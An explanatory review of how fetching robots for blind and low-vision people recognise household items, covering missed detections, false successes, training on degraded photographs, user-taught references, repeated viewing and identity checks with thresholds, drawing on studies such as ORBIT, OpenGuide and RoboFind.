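# Robustness of object recognition in robots that fetch items for blind and low-vision people

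## How a fetching robot recognises an item, and where it can go wrong

A fetching robot is a mobile machine with an arm and a gripper that finds a household object on request, picks it up and brings it to a person. Such a robot would be useful to blind and low-vision people (those with no sight, or with partial sight that glasses do not correct), because finding something that has moved from its usual place can be slow and tiring. *OpenGuide* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government estimate that about 12 million Americans aged 40 and over have impaired vision, including a million who are totally blind.

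Object recognition software matches the robot's camera images to the item the user asked for. All home robots need it, but its mistakes are harder to catch when the user is blind. If the robot picks up mushroom soup instead of tomato, a sighted user will see the mistake before taking the can, while a blind user may not notice until after opening it. If the robot brings the wrong bottle of pills, a blind user may never notice.

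### One request, from speech to handover

Suppose the user says "bring me the tomato soup" and the kitchen shelf holds four cans of soup, one of them tomato.

The robot first has to turn a spoken request into words and the words into a description of the target. *NaviSense* (Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does this in a phone app that guides a blind person's hand to an object. Speech software on the phone transcribes the request, and a language model interprets it and asks for clarification where needed. If the software mishears "tomato" as "potato", the robot may bring the wrong can even if every later step works correctly. Details can also be lost when every word is heard correctly. In one OpenGuide trial, a request for the speaker's own umbrella and the backpack brought that morning became "umbrella, backpack", which would match any umbrella and any backpack.

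It helps if the robot can ask the user questions. *Guide dog 2.0* (Muntinga, 2026) describes a talking robot guide dog from Binghamton University. In a computer simulation with 77 requests from 16 students, its software identified the right destination 94.8 per cent of the time when it could ask such questions. It also coped with input in which almost one character in three was wrong. But those requests were for places in a building, and a kitchen cupboard probably holds more things with nearly the same name than an office floor does.

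The robot then drives to the kitchen to search for the soup, pointing its cameras at likely places. Many current systems use a vision-language model for this step, which takes images and text and outputs text or, in some versions, a matching score or a position in the image. Xu and colleagues use one to score how well each camera view matches the words of the request, so that the robot heads for promising parts of the room. If the soup never comes into view, because it is behind a closed door or on a shelf above the camera, no recogniser can find it. This is a failure of search rather than recognition, but the user hears the same "not found" in both cases.

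Once the shelf is in view, a detector marks the regions of the image that fit the description and usually gives each a confidence score. The phone app sends a video frame to a small vision-language model, which returns the object's position in the image. The app then uses the phone's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to turn that position into a point in space. A robot needs the same kind of point to reach for an object with its arm. A missed detection occurs when the can is in the image but the detector returns nothing, or returns a score too low for the software to act on.

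If the shelf holds four cans of soup and only one is tomato, the detector may well return four bounding boxes, and the robot has to choose between them. Even if the detector recognised soup cans without fail, a robot that chose at random would bring tomato soup one time in four. Category recognition identifies a kind of thing, such as a backpack, while instance recognition identifies one particular thing, such as this user's backpack. A request for tomato soup falls between the two, because any can of tomato soup will do, but other soups come in cans of the same shape and size with mostly the same label.

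A vision-language model can often make the choice by reading the word "tomato" on the label, without a stored photograph of the product. This is an advance on older detectors, which worked from a fixed list of object types. However, the label must face the camera and be sharp enough to read, and the model may answer just as fluently when the print is illegible. For personal belongings such as a backpack, which has no such label, the robot needs reference pictures from the user. *RoboFind* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collects these by having the user film the object with a phone from several sides.

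Some systems add a verification step, which compares the chosen object with the description or the reference pictures a second time. This step can accept a wrong object (a false acceptance) or reject the right one (a false rejection). If it accepts an object only when its score *s* reaches a threshold *T*, then raising *T* reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The designer can also allow abstention, where the system says it does not know or asks a question instead of giving an answer.

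Recognition can also fail during the grasp. The view changes as the arm closes in, the fingers hide part of the shelf, and a nudge may move the cans. The gripper can then close on the can next to the one the software picked. Force and contact sensors can confirm that the gripper holds something, but not what it is. *GuideFetch* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) carefully checks contact, lift and hold in a simulated fetching robot, but the software has the object's identity from the start.

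At the handover, the robot gives the object to the user, the only one who might still catch a mistake. If the user asked for two things, such as a morning and an evening medicine in matching bottles, the robot also has to make clear which is which. Otherwise the user can take the wrong dose even though the robot fetched both bottles correctly. Finally, the robot reports what it has brought. It may say "Here is your tomato soup" because it read the label at close range a second earlier, or only because the arm completed its programme, and the user hears the same sentence either way.

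### Two kinds of failure

Most of these faults reach the user as either a missed detection or a false success. After a missed detection, the user waits or hears "not found". In a false success, the robot reports that it has found or brought the requested item when it has the wrong one. For example, a user who asked for tomato soup and was handed mushroom would have good reason to think it was tomato.

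A missed detection is usually less harmful than a false success, because the user knows that the task has failed and can try again, look for the can by hand or ring a neighbour. It can still do harm, since someone who hears that there is no more of a medicine in the cupboard may go without it. Sridhar and colleagues found both kinds of error when they ran their app's detector on video of cluttered household scenes. The detector mistook penne for rotini, another pasta shape, and missed dishwasher pods that other objects partly hid.

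A false success does no lasting harm if the user notices it in time. If the user accepts the wrong item or label as correct, it becomes an undetected error. The robot's recogniser determines how many false successes occur, but how many become undetected errors also depends on the object, its packaging and the person holding it.

### What a home does to an image

A perturbation is a change in the image or scene that leaves the object's identity unchanged, such as a shadow over a can of tomato soup. Robustness is how well a recogniser keeps its accuracy under such changes. A recogniser can be very accurate on clear, centred product photographs but not very robust.

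Some perturbations come from the camera. Photographs taken while the robot is moving can be blurred, especially in dim rooms, where the camera needs a longer exposure. Bad framing can cut off part of the can or leave it tiny in the distance. People who photograph things they cannot see have similar trouble with phones. A robot can in principle drive back and take another picture, which is one of its advantages over an app.

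Other failures come from conditions in the room. If an item is turned so that its label faces the wall, the camera captures only a bar code and a table of ingredients. Glare from a window can wash out a strip of a shiny can. Darkness deserves more attention than it gets, since a person with no sight who lives alone has little reason to switch on a light. A robot may still be able to navigate in the dark. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Hardware Guide* describes a machine that uses lidar to find its charging dock without light. However, lidar measures shape, so it can't distinguish between soup cans of the same shape. Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, and clutter, where many objects crowd the view, are normal on most kitchen shelves. Reza and Billah (2023), in *Robot-Mediated Assistance*, list changing light, occlusion and changing surroundings among the main challenges for robot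 perception.

The products themselves can also cause errors. Look-alike items are different products that share shape, size and weight, such as two cans of soft drink or two pill bottles. Before building their app, Sridhar and colleagues interviewed blind and low-vision people, who complained that existing tools failed on items with similar packaging. Redesigned packaging puts a new label on the same product, so stored reference pictures go out of date. These conditions can also combine. It is easy to recognise a turned can as soup, or to tell tomato from mushroom when the cans face forward, but if both cans are turned, the picture may show no difference between them.

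Machine vision researchers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial changes, which someone makes on purpose to fool a recogniser, for instance by adding a sticker whose pattern is computed to produce a wrong label. Engineers who study such attacks look for the worst image an attacker could construct. The failures described above involve no attacker, so for a fetching robot in a private home it is more useful to measure how often recognition fails across the light, mess and angles found in the user's rooms.

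### What the user can check without sight

Xu and colleagues note that people without reliable visual cues depend on touch, sound and memorised layouts, and that even a small change in the surroundings can disrupt these. How well these help someone identify an object the robot has delivered varies a great deal.

A person can tell a can from a carton and a screw cap from a ring pull by touch, and can feel any mark the owner has added, such as a rubber band round one of two bottles. They can tell full from empty and large from small by weight, and liquid from powder or pasta by shaking the package. Smell works for coffee, soap and anything already open, but hardly at all for a sealed can. Many low-vision users can also hold an object close and make out its colour or large print.

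A user who checks items by touch will nearly always notice if the robot brings a shoe instead of a can of soup, and will often notice if it brings a carton of milk. It is harder to tell a manufacturer's mushroom soup from its tomato soup, because both come in the same can, weigh about the same and move in much the same way when shaken. Items that look alike to a camera tend to feel alike too, so the user's check is weakest in many of the cases where it is most needed. But two boxes with near-identical fronts may differ in depth, which a user would feel at once.

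When a robot fetches an item, the user also loses the cue of where it stood. A person who takes the second can from the left knows that tomato soup always stands there, but if a robot brings the can, the person lacks that cue unless the robot says where it found it. Evidence from phone apps therefore applies only partly to fetching robots, because app users reach for the object themselves. In their user study, Sridhar and colleagues also stocked the shelf with eight items that they chose to vary in look and feel, which makes a wrong pick easier to notice than it would be on a shelf of soup cans.

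### What exists in late 2026

No company appears to sell a fetching robot to blind and low-vision users, although a small pilot or regional product may have gone unnoticed. The devices that get attention do not fetch items. Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, lists robot guide dogs, a robotic cane and smart glasses that describe the scene.

Research prototypes cover parts of the task. RoboFind searches for a personal object, and OpenGuide searches for an object and leads the user to it, but neither has an arm. GuideFetch picks up and delivers objects, but only in simulation. *See Spot Guide* (2024) reports preliminary trials of navigation and retrieval with a commercial four-legged robot. A guide dog handler with impaired vision helped design its interfaces, but the trial participants were sighted. None of the four systems was tested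 with blind and low-vision users on the whole task, from spoken request to an object in the hand.

General home robots come closer in hardware. The most relevant is Stretch 4, a slim wheeled robot with a telescoping arm that the Californian company Hello Robot launched in May 2026. According to Hello Robot's data sheet, *Stretch 4* (2026), the arm reaches 55 centimetres plus a short wrist and lifts 2.5 kilograms at full extension, which is more than enough for soup. The robot has three colour cameras in its head and a depth camera at the wrist. It costs $29,950, Fox News reports, and comes with demonstration software that uses a vision-language model for grasping.

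Hello Robot's data sheet restricts the Stretch 4 to "research, development, and laboratory use only". The hardware guide adds that the robot is not for general home use by consumers and lacks the certifications for it. The sales page, *Buy Stretch 4*, says the company is working towards more certifications. Some units are nevertheless in homes. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, follows one that a University of New Hampshire laboratory has placed with a couple in Durham. The robot mostly gives reminders and leads exercises for a man with dementia. The story notes that a typical Stretch 4 can also fetch a water bottle and help read the small print on a prescription.

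It does not describe either member of the couple as blind, and Fox News expects the robot to help people with severe mobility impairments first, with a person controlling or supervising it. A supervisor who can see will notice the gripper closing on the wrong can, so the same robot, with the same error rate, is less safe when the supervisor cannot see.

Other household machines are less able to do this task or further from being sold. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, still needs human help with its chores. In May, The Gadgeteer's *Home Robots in 2026* (2026) listed NEO as open for pre-order and found that almost none of the home robots announced in January had reached people's homes.

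### Four views and three questions

People who work on assistive recognition differ on where to focus their effort. Some focus on recognition itself, reasoning that a model that copes with blur, shadow and turned labels makes fewer errors for anyone to catch. Others accept that recognition will stay imperfect and have the robot verify its find, and abstain when the evidence is weak. A third group leaves the final check to the user and has the robot supply the information for it, such as the text on the label or the place where the object stood. A fourth group treats critical items such as medicines separately and relies on codes, tags or a human helper for them. Reza and Billah, for example, imagine a remote assistant who directs a robot to the right medicine bottle in an older person's cabinet.

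Let *F* be the share of requests that end in a false success, and *c* the share of those false successes that the user catches in time. The share of requests that end in an undetected error is then *U* = *F* × (1 − *c*). If one fetch in twenty brought the wrong item and users caught four in five of these mistakes, one fetch in a hundred would leave someone with a wrong item that they believed was right. Better recognition and verification lower *F*, though verification may also lead to more "not found" answers, and a good final check raises *c*. The disagreement is therefore about how often recognition fails in real homes, how many of the errors users catch, and how low *U* must be before a person can sensibly rely on the robot to fetch soup, or to fetch pills.

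## The case for making recognition itself more robust

If a robot brings the wrong item a tenth as often, its user has about a tenth as many undetected errors, even if the user checks no better than before. This is the main argument for working on *F*, the rate of false successes, before anything else. Later safeguards can fail too, and they take time or effort at every fetch. In *The Perceptual Gap*, a review of research on how AI systems explain their answers, Choudhury (2026) points out that a blind user of a recognition app cannot inspect the picture behind the answer. The apps tend to offer a confidence percentage, which explains little, and users in earlier interviews complained that questioning an answer took a lot of time or effort. A recogniser that rarely erred would spare them most of this work.

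Engineers can make recognition more robust through the training images, examples that the user records, and the robot's ability to move and look again.

### Training on blurred and badly framed photographs

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the network until images of the same thing get similar embeddings. If all the training images are sharp and centred, the network isn't trained to give a blurred image of a can an embedding similar to that of a sharp one. Blur removes the fine edges of the lettering and bad framing cuts off the outline, so the embedding may be closer to that of another product. Engineers call this mismatch between the training images and the images in use a distribution shift.

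The network's confidence can stay high even when its accuracy falls. In an example from *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2023), a captioning model, which writes short descriptions of images, described a photographed medicine container as a bottle of seasoning with high confidence.

The obvious remedy is to train on the kind of images the system will encounter. The largest source of such images is VizWiz, a phone app that blind people used to send photographs to remote helpers for description. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) uses 39,181 of these photographs, which crowdworkers labelled for flaws. Yu and colleagues report that 55.6 per cent were badly framed, 41.0 per cent blurred and 17.5 per cent rotated, while about 5 per cent were too dark and a similar share too bright.

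Yu and colleagues trained one type of captioning network on different sets of images and scored it with CIDEr, a measure that rises as the captions come closer to those that people wrote for the same images. The network scored 19.4 on blind people's images after training on a standard set of mostly clean photographs, and 60.5 after training on blind people's images instead.

They then added damaged copies of the training images. Their software cut up to a fifth off each side, rotated the image by up to 45 degrees, blurred it, changed the contrast or blanked out a rectangle. Each copy kept the caption of its original, so the network learned to give the same description despite the damage. The researchers also added a penalty whenever the outputs for the two versions differed, and the score rose to 62.6.

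The real photographs brought nearly all of the gain, and the artificial damage added about two points. On the worst images, those that at most two of five people could describe, the artificial damage raised the score only slightly, from 37.1 to between 37.7 and 40.0, depending on the version. CIDEr is also an imprecise measure of recognition for fetching, because "a can of soup on a shelf" would score well whether the soup was tomato or mushroom.

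Training on large amounts of data, without special photographs, did not solve the problem for CLIP, a model that matches images to text and forms part of many recognisers. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions, trained on between 80 million and 3.8 billion captioned images. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on blind people's images than on images from the web, and even the best version had a gap of 6.7 points. Occlusion and poor lighting particularly reduced accuracy.

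Larger training sets raised accuracy overall, but the gap between everyday objects and those that assist blind people, such as Braille note-takers, stayed roughly constant. Captions in three web collections mentioned the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. Models have grown a great deal since 2023 and probably recognize both kinds of object better now. But the web also has few pictures of many ordinary things, and a supermarket's own brand of soup may be as rare in a training set as a Braille note-taker.

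Some images also lack the information that a recogniser needs. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), which examines how image quality affects the captions that vision-language models give to products, cites an analysis in which only 46 per cent of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. Training cannot restore a drug name that the camera did not record. The same paper criticises researchers for mostly trying to get blind people to take better photographs, when they should also study how models behave if a good photograph is not possible. That criticism is fair for phone apps but applies less to a robot, which can retake the picture without bothering anyone.

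A robot's images also differ from phone photographs. The robot can aim its own camera, so it should cut off fewer objects, but it photographs them from further away, from a height limited by its body, and sometimes while moving. Developers would therefore need training images taken by robots in people's homes, including homes where nobody turns on the light. VizWiz can only partly replace these images.

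### Teaching the system one's own things

General training sets don't include a particular user's keys. In personal teaching, the user records a few images or videos of an object, and the system stores a reference for it. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main public dataset for this task, for which 77 blind and low-vision people used their phones to film 486 of their own objects in 3,822 videos. "Clean" videos show the object alone, and "clutter" videos show it among other things.

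The simplest method they tested, prototypical networks, averages the embeddings of the recorded frames of object *k* into one reference, *m*ₖ. To identify the object in a new image, the system computes the image's embedding and picks the object whose *m*ₖ is closest. Teaching the system a new object requires computing one more average but no retraining.

For each of 17 people whose recordings had not been used to train the networks, the four methods learned the person's objects from clean videos and then named the object in every frame of other videos. They named 65 to 71 per cent of frames correctly in clean videos, but only 50 to 54 per cent in cluttered ones. Accuracy varied widely between people and was as low as 25 per cent for some. Training the networks instead on an older collection of mostly tidy images lowered accuracy on the clean videos by 6 to 8 percentage points for the two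 least affected methods, and from 71 to 43 per cent for the most affected.

These were small networks, and researchers have since tried stronger ones on the same recordings. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), for example, reuses 1,069 of the clips. The clutter result matters most for fetching, because people will record an object alone on a table and then lose it on a crowded shelf.

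*Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023) describes Find My Things, a phone app that Microsoft's researchers based on this idea. The user touches the phone to the object, then draws the phone back towards the shoulder while the app films. The user does this four times, with the object turned and on different surfaces. The app picks 20 frames from each video and averages the 80 embeddings into one reference, which takes about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. To find the object, the user sweeps the phone around the room. The app compares parts of each frame with the reference, and once the match passes a high threshold, it guides the user with sounds and vibration. Microsoft added the feature to Seeing AI, its free talking-camera app, in 2024.

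Eight blind and low-vision people aged 14 to 25 helped design the recording procedure. They found it hard to know whether the object was in the frame, but constant spoken guidance was stressful, so the app gives feedback only when the object leaves the frame. They had to think harder when they could film an object any way they liked, and choosing suitable backgrounds was tiring, so the app now suggests a table, a chair and the floor. Some misunderstood what the software needed. One filmed her headphones from far away, hoping the app would then find them from far away, which does not work.

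Several people also tried to improve recognition by recording more, but this made it worse. Taking more than 20 frames from each video cut accuracy by 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the extra blurred frames made the average less reliable. *Find My Things* (Wen, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for the four-video limit.

Imperfect recordings can teach a recognition system better than perfect ones. In a test on 158 ORBIT objects, Morrison and colleagues got 90.5 per cent accuracy when all the teaching frames were sharp and well framed, and 97.0 per cent when four in five were blurred and badly framed. Elsewhere in the paper the same kind of network scores only about 70 per cent on ORBIT, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either figure. The likely explanation is again distribution shift, since the frames in use are blurred too. If so,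 users need not worry much about taking poor videos, and a robot should learn an object through its own camera where it can, for example while the user holds it up to the camera, because references from a phone would bring back some of the mismatch between teaching and use.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people then used the app in their own surroundings. On average they taught it an object in 2.4 minutes, and in about one minute after some practice. The app helped at least somewhat in 71 of 86 searches, or 83 per cent. The team excluded another 30 searches with technical errors, and counting those as failures would lower the rate to 61 per cent. When the object was in view and within four metres, the recogniser located it correctly 72.4 per cent of the time. It failed on white earphones on a white tile and on surfaces with glare or too little light. It also mistook distant things of similar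 shape and colour for the target, such as white fluff for a white charger, but that error often went away as the user came closer.

A robot could use most of this. RoboFind already searches with references its user has filmed, and a robot's computer can run a larger network than a phone can. But the gain from size alone may be modest. In Morrison and colleagues' comparison, the app's network scored 70 per cent, and a network with more than twenty times as many parameters scored about 75 per cent.

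### Moving and looking again

Roboticists have long worked on robots that move to improve a bad view. Kasaei's *Interactive Open-Ended Learning for 3D Object Recognition* (2018) describes a robot that learns objects from a human teacher, merges several views of an object into one model and predicts which viewpoint to try next.

OpenGuide, the robot that searches for objects and leads its user to them, uses a planner to decide where to look again. As the robot drives, the software records the vision-language model's score for each camera view on the matching part of a floor map, giving the centre of the image more weight than the edges. If the robot views the same spot twice, the map holds a weighted average of the two scores. A separate detector marks the objects it recognises, and if one of them is the target, the robot drives straight to it.

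If the detector has found nothing, the planner chooses where the robot should go next. It treats the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for choosing actions when the robot cannot directly observe something it needs to know, here the object's location. The planner keeps a belief, which is a list of candidate places with a probability for each, for example 0.6 for the shelf, 0.3 for the table and 0.1 for the worktop. It then simulates many sequences of moves, subtracting points for distance travelled and adding points for exploring new ground and for reaching the target, and picks the move with the best expected total.

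The probabilities have to fall when the robot looks and finds nothing, or it would keep returning to the most promising shelf. Xu and colleagues lower a place's value along an S-shaped curve,

1 / (1 + e^((*u* − *τ*)/*κ*)),

where *u* is the number of times the robot has updated that spot on the map, *τ* is the number at which the value has dropped to half, and *κ* sets how sharply it drops. With *τ* = 10 and *κ* = 2, numbers chosen here for illustration, a spot keeps 95 per cent of its value after 4 updates but only 5 per cent after 16. A shelf that the robot has glimpsed from the doorway therefore stays on the list, and the robot can return to it from another angle. This is how the system recovers from a missed detection. Finder, an earlier system, always drives to the edge of the explored area, so it may never go back to an object it has passed.

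Xu and colleagues simulated 120 searches, each for two or three objects, in five scanned buildings. OpenGuide found all the objects in 55.0 per cent of searches and Finder in 28.3 per cent. OpenGuide's rate fell to 45.0 per cent without the decaying values and to 27.5 per cent without the POMDP planner, so the planning contributed more than the decay.

They also ran 48 trials with a real robot, 18 in a small flat and 30 in an office. Each trial involved two or three objects, and the robot had to find all of them to succeed. It did so in 26 trials, or 54 per cent. Two trials failed because of communication errors and four because the robot collided or got stuck. Of the 42 in which it reached the search area, 11 failed because the detector missed or misidentified an object and 5 because the robot stopped too far away. The robot failed all three searches for a fork, a bowl and a spoon, and all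 three for an apple and a banana. If the finds were independent, the overall success rate would imply roughly 74 to 82 per cent for one object, which is a fairer figure for a single fetch.

The trials tested the robot's search, and Xu and colleagues report no blind or low-vision participants. The targets were kinds of object, such as a bottle or a bowl, so the results give little evidence of how well the robot would find one particular bottle. Looking again also takes time. In one trial the robot took 542 seconds, about nine minutes, to find a toothbrush in a flat of 44 square metres.

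The design protects much better against missed detections than against false successes. If the detector mistakes mushroom soup for tomato soup, the robot drives to the mushroom soup and ends the search. The paper does not separate objects that the detector missed from those it misidentified.

### When a second view helps

To lower the rate of false successes, the robot must combine several views before it settles on an answer. Suppose a shelf holds one can of tomato soup and one of mushroom, and the recogniser names a can correctly from a single view 80 per cent of the time. If both answers are equally likely at the start and the recogniser answers "tomato" from one view, the odds that the can is tomato are 4 to 1. If it gives the same answer from a second view, and its errors in the two views are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The two views will disagree about a third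 of the time, and the robot will then have to look again or ask.

If glare hides the same word in both pictures, or both cans show the same large red tomato because the mushroom soup also contains tomato, the second view repeats the first view's mistake. Two matching answers are then no more reliable than one. Real cases fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. The table shows how likely the answer is to be correct when all views agree, including a case where half of the errors come from a shared cause that misleads every view.

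| Errors from a shared cause | One view | Two views agree | Three views agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Half | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When half of the errors recur in every view, a second view helps a little and a third does not help at all, because nearly all the errors left after the second view are the recurring ones.

The ORBIT results suggest that shared errors are common. Massiceti and colleagues identified the object in each clutter video by a vote across its frames. The videos averaged about 450 frames, so the vote would almost always have been right if the errors had been independent. It was right in 58 to 63 per cent of videos, not far above the 50 to 54 per cent for single frames. However, frames from one short video are very alike. A robot would gain little from ten more pictures taken from the same spot, but it would get more varied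 views by driving round the table. It gains most if the new view removes the likely cause of the error, for instance if it moves sideways to escape glare, comes closer to read small print or turns the can to show its label.

### Rare and look-alike products

Critics of this approach object that a high average can hide poor results on the items where errors matter most. A robot might receive 1,000 requests, 950 for distinctive items and 50 for look-alikes. If it gets 5 of the distinctive items and 10 of the look-alikes wrong, its overall accuracy is 98.5 per cent, but it fails on one look-alike in five. The user will struggle to detect two-thirds of its errors by touch.

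Personal teaching has not solved this. In a study by Kacorri and colleagues (2017), cited by Morrison and colleagues, blind participants particularly liked the idea of telling apart things that feel the same, such as bottles of shampoo. Yet Find My Things encourages users to teach it things that look different, such as keys and a wallet, rather than a red and a green marker. In early tests, the model gave wrong answers with very high confidence when distinguishing similar things. Averaging makes this worse, since two cans whose labels differ in one word have nearly the same average.

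Supporters can reply that these methods compared overall appearance, while a current vision-language model can read the label. For rare objects, a few examples can make up for missing training data, and Massiceti and colleagues found that as few as five images reduced CLIP's disadvantage in some cases. Reading the label works well for soup if the camera has a clear view of it. It is less reliable for two pill bottles whose labels differ only in the dose, because the robot has to read one small number correctly and nothing else in the picture would reveal a mistake.

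More robust recognition would be enough on its own only if *F* were as low as the rate of undetected errors the user can accept, assuming the user catches none of them. *F* would have to be that low for the look-alikes on the user's own shelves, in the user's own lighting. The robot would need to reach a view that shows the difference between two products, and its errors from different views would have to be largely independent. It would also have to keep up with new packaging. OpenGuide made detection errors in 11 of 42 searches, and a phone recogniser fails to locate more than a quarter of the objects in front of it. Both systems fall far short of that standard, though they use older and smaller models than a robot could carry today.

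## The case for a robot that verifies its find and declines when unsure

Even a very good recogniser will sometimes pick the wrong can. People who favour verification therefore have the robot treat whatever it finds as a candidate and report success only if the candidate passes a separate identity check. If the candidate fails, the robot keeps searching, asks a question or says that it does not know.

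The check can succeed where the search went wrong because it is an easier task. The search software scans whole rooms in images where a can may be a few pixels wide, while the check examines one object up close, with the robot standing still. If the search stops at a wrong object in 20 of 100 requests, and the check lets through 1 in 20 of those, about 1 request in 100 ends in a false success. This assumes that the check does not tend to fail on the same objects that misled the search, which critics of the approach doubt.

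### How RoboFind checks a candidate

RoboFind, the search system from Liu and colleagues, provides the most direct test on a real robot. Its four-legged robot stops near the object, and the user's phone announces the result.

The user teaches an object much as in Find My Things, with four clips that show the front, the side, the top and one more view against a different background. From these clips, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that can process images and text, writes a profile with the object's category, a search instruction, and a note on whether the object gets moved around, like a cup, or belongs in one place, like the chair at a particular desk. If it belongs in one place, the profile can also include an anchor, which is something else that should be visible in the same picture.

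The software also builds a set of reference pictures. A detector cuts the object out of sampled frames, and the software discards crops that are blurred, too small or cut off at the edge. It keeps at most eight of the rest, chosen to differ from one another, and turns each into an embedding of 768 numbers.

The search instruction gives only the item's category and sometimes its colour, such as "black umbrella", because the navigation model cannot reliably use finer detail. The model therefore cannot tell the user's black umbrella from a visitor's. When it outputs "stop" three times in a row, the robot halts and the software passes a stored camera image to the identity check.

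The check finds the most likely umbrella in the image, computes its embedding *c* and compares it with each reference embedding *r*ᵢ:

*S* = max(*c* · *r*₁, *c* · *r*₂, …, *c* · *r*ₙ), with *n* at most 8.

All the embeddings have length one, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two of them. It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common. The candidate passes if *S* is at least 0.6, a value that Liu and colleagues set by experience. Because *S* is the highest match, the object has to resemble only one of the stored views. If three references give 0.41, 0.55 and 0.68, the candidate passes with 0.68, although the average is 0.55. This suits an umbrella, which looks quite different from the side and from the top, but every extra reference is another picture that a wrong object might match.

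If the object belongs in one place, the detector must also find the anchor in the image. The software rejects a candidate if it detects nothing of the right category or if the anchor is missing. A movable object that scores below 0.6 counts as uncertain. When a candidate is rejected or uncertain, the robot makes a fixed recovery move (which turns it about 51 degrees on average), clears the navigation model's history and starts searching again.

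### Twenty searches, with and without the check

Liu and colleagues ran 20 searches, two for each of ten objects, in household settings that ranged from a bathroom to a garden, with up to two similar objects as distractors. RoboFind reached the right object in 17 searches, reported a wrong one as found in 1, and failed to finish 2. Liu and colleagues count both unfinished searches as timeouts, although one ended when the connection was interrupted after 312.5 seconds, well short of the ten-minute limit.

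For comparison, the same 20 runs were each cut off at the robot's first stop, as if it had no identity check. The robot had stopped at the right object in only 5 runs and at a wrong one in 15. When it carried on from the 15 wrong stops, 12 searches succeeded, one ended in a false success and two timed out.

The comparison holds the room, starting position and navigation model constant, which is a strength. But the baseline was reconstructed from RoboFind's own runs and never operated as a separate system. It cannot time out, and it received only a category and perhaps a colour, so it was bound to do badly wherever two umbrellas were in reach. The result is good evidence that a robot searching for a particular object needs some identity check, but weaker evidence for this one. With only 20 searches, the true rate of false successes could be several times higher than one in twenty.

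Liu and colleagues also ran 12 searches, for six of the ten objects, in which GPT-6 Astra, a strong general model, navigated and decided when to stop. Astra succeeded in 5 of the 12, while RoboFind succeeded in 10 of its 12 searches for the same objects. Astra often stopped at the wrong object, though the paper is inconsistent about the exact number. Its results table lists all seven failed searches as false successes (58 per cent of the 12), but the text describes six stops at wrong objects (50 per cent) and one search for a green plant that ended without a stable stop.

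The trials included no blind or low-vision people, so it is unknown how well the check works with references that a blind person films at home, or how long people would wait for an answer. The trials also left out the grasp and the handover.

### What the check lets through and what it turns away

Over the 20 searches, the check handled 48 candidates.

| Candidate | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
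| Right object | 17 | 3 |
| Wrong object | 1 | 27 |

The false-acceptance rate was 3.6 per cent (1 in 28) and the false-rejection rate was 15 per cent (3 in 20). That is a sensible balance for this user because a false rejection does not have to end the search. After rejecting the right garden chair, the robot returned to it and accepted it two candidates later.

The scores in the failed cases show why it is hard to improve the balance by moving the threshold. The robot accepted the wrong object, a brown chair with *S* = 0.672, and only a threshold above 0.672 would have stopped it. But the robot also rejected the right suitcase at 0.507 and the right garden chair at 0.458, and accepting both would have required a threshold no higher than 0.458. Liu and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholds, which might be stricter for a chair that resembles many other chairs. But to set a threshold for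 each object, the software would need pictures of the things it might confuse with the target, and the user films only the target.

Checking for an anchor did not help. The software found one all 12 times it looked, including beside the wrong brown chair. This is not very surprising, since a similar chair is likely to stand near the same furniture.

The rate for a single candidate also understates the risk over a whole search. RoboFind met an average of 1.4 wrong candidates per search. If a search in a fuller home met five, each with the same independent 1-in-28 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − (27/28)⁵, or about 17 per cent. The risk is higher still when the object is absent. If the user left the umbrella on a bus, every candidate is wrong, and the robot keeps checking new ones until one passes or time runs out. Success in these trials meant reaching the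 object, so they did not measure how often the robot correctly reports that an object is absent.

Look-alike items would probably also raise the false-acceptance rate, because two cans of soup from one maker are likely to have more similar embeddings than two of the backpacks, towels or umbrellas in these trials.

Verification takes little time. Successful searches lasted 225.5 seconds on average, of which verification took 5.2. The delay comes from what the robot does after rejecting a candidate. Recovery moves took 36.0 seconds, and further searching and other running time took 106.6. The robot also travelled 7.4 metres per search, compared with 2.4 metres to its first stop. A user who wants an umbrella would probably accept a few minutes' wait, but might not accept a robot that passes by the right suitcase and then searches until it times out, as happened once.

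### Asking instead of answering

RoboFind does not tell the user when it labels a candidate "uncertain". The label applied to 8 of the 30 candidates that the robot did not accept, and the robot treated them just like the other 22. The phone app shows only that the search is running, has found the object, has stopped or has failed. Liu and colleagues propose that a later version ask for confirmation when a candidate is ambiguous. If the robot had asked about every candidate that scored between 0.45 and 0.7, it would have asked about the brown chair, the suitcase and the garden chair, along with any correct finds in that range.

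A robot that declines more often makes fewer errors but leaves more requests unfulfilled. How useful this is depends on how closely low confidence tracks error. If nearly all wrong answers have low scores, a moderate threshold removes most of them and loses few correct ones. If the recogniser is as confident when it mistakes mushroom soup for tomato soup as when it identifies tomato soup correctly, a higher threshold removes right and wrong answers alike.

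A designer can pick the threshold by trial, as with RoboFind's 0.6, or derive it from a chosen error rate. The best-known way to derive it is conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for robots called KnowNo, in which the robot acts if the set holds one option and asks a person to choose if it holds several.

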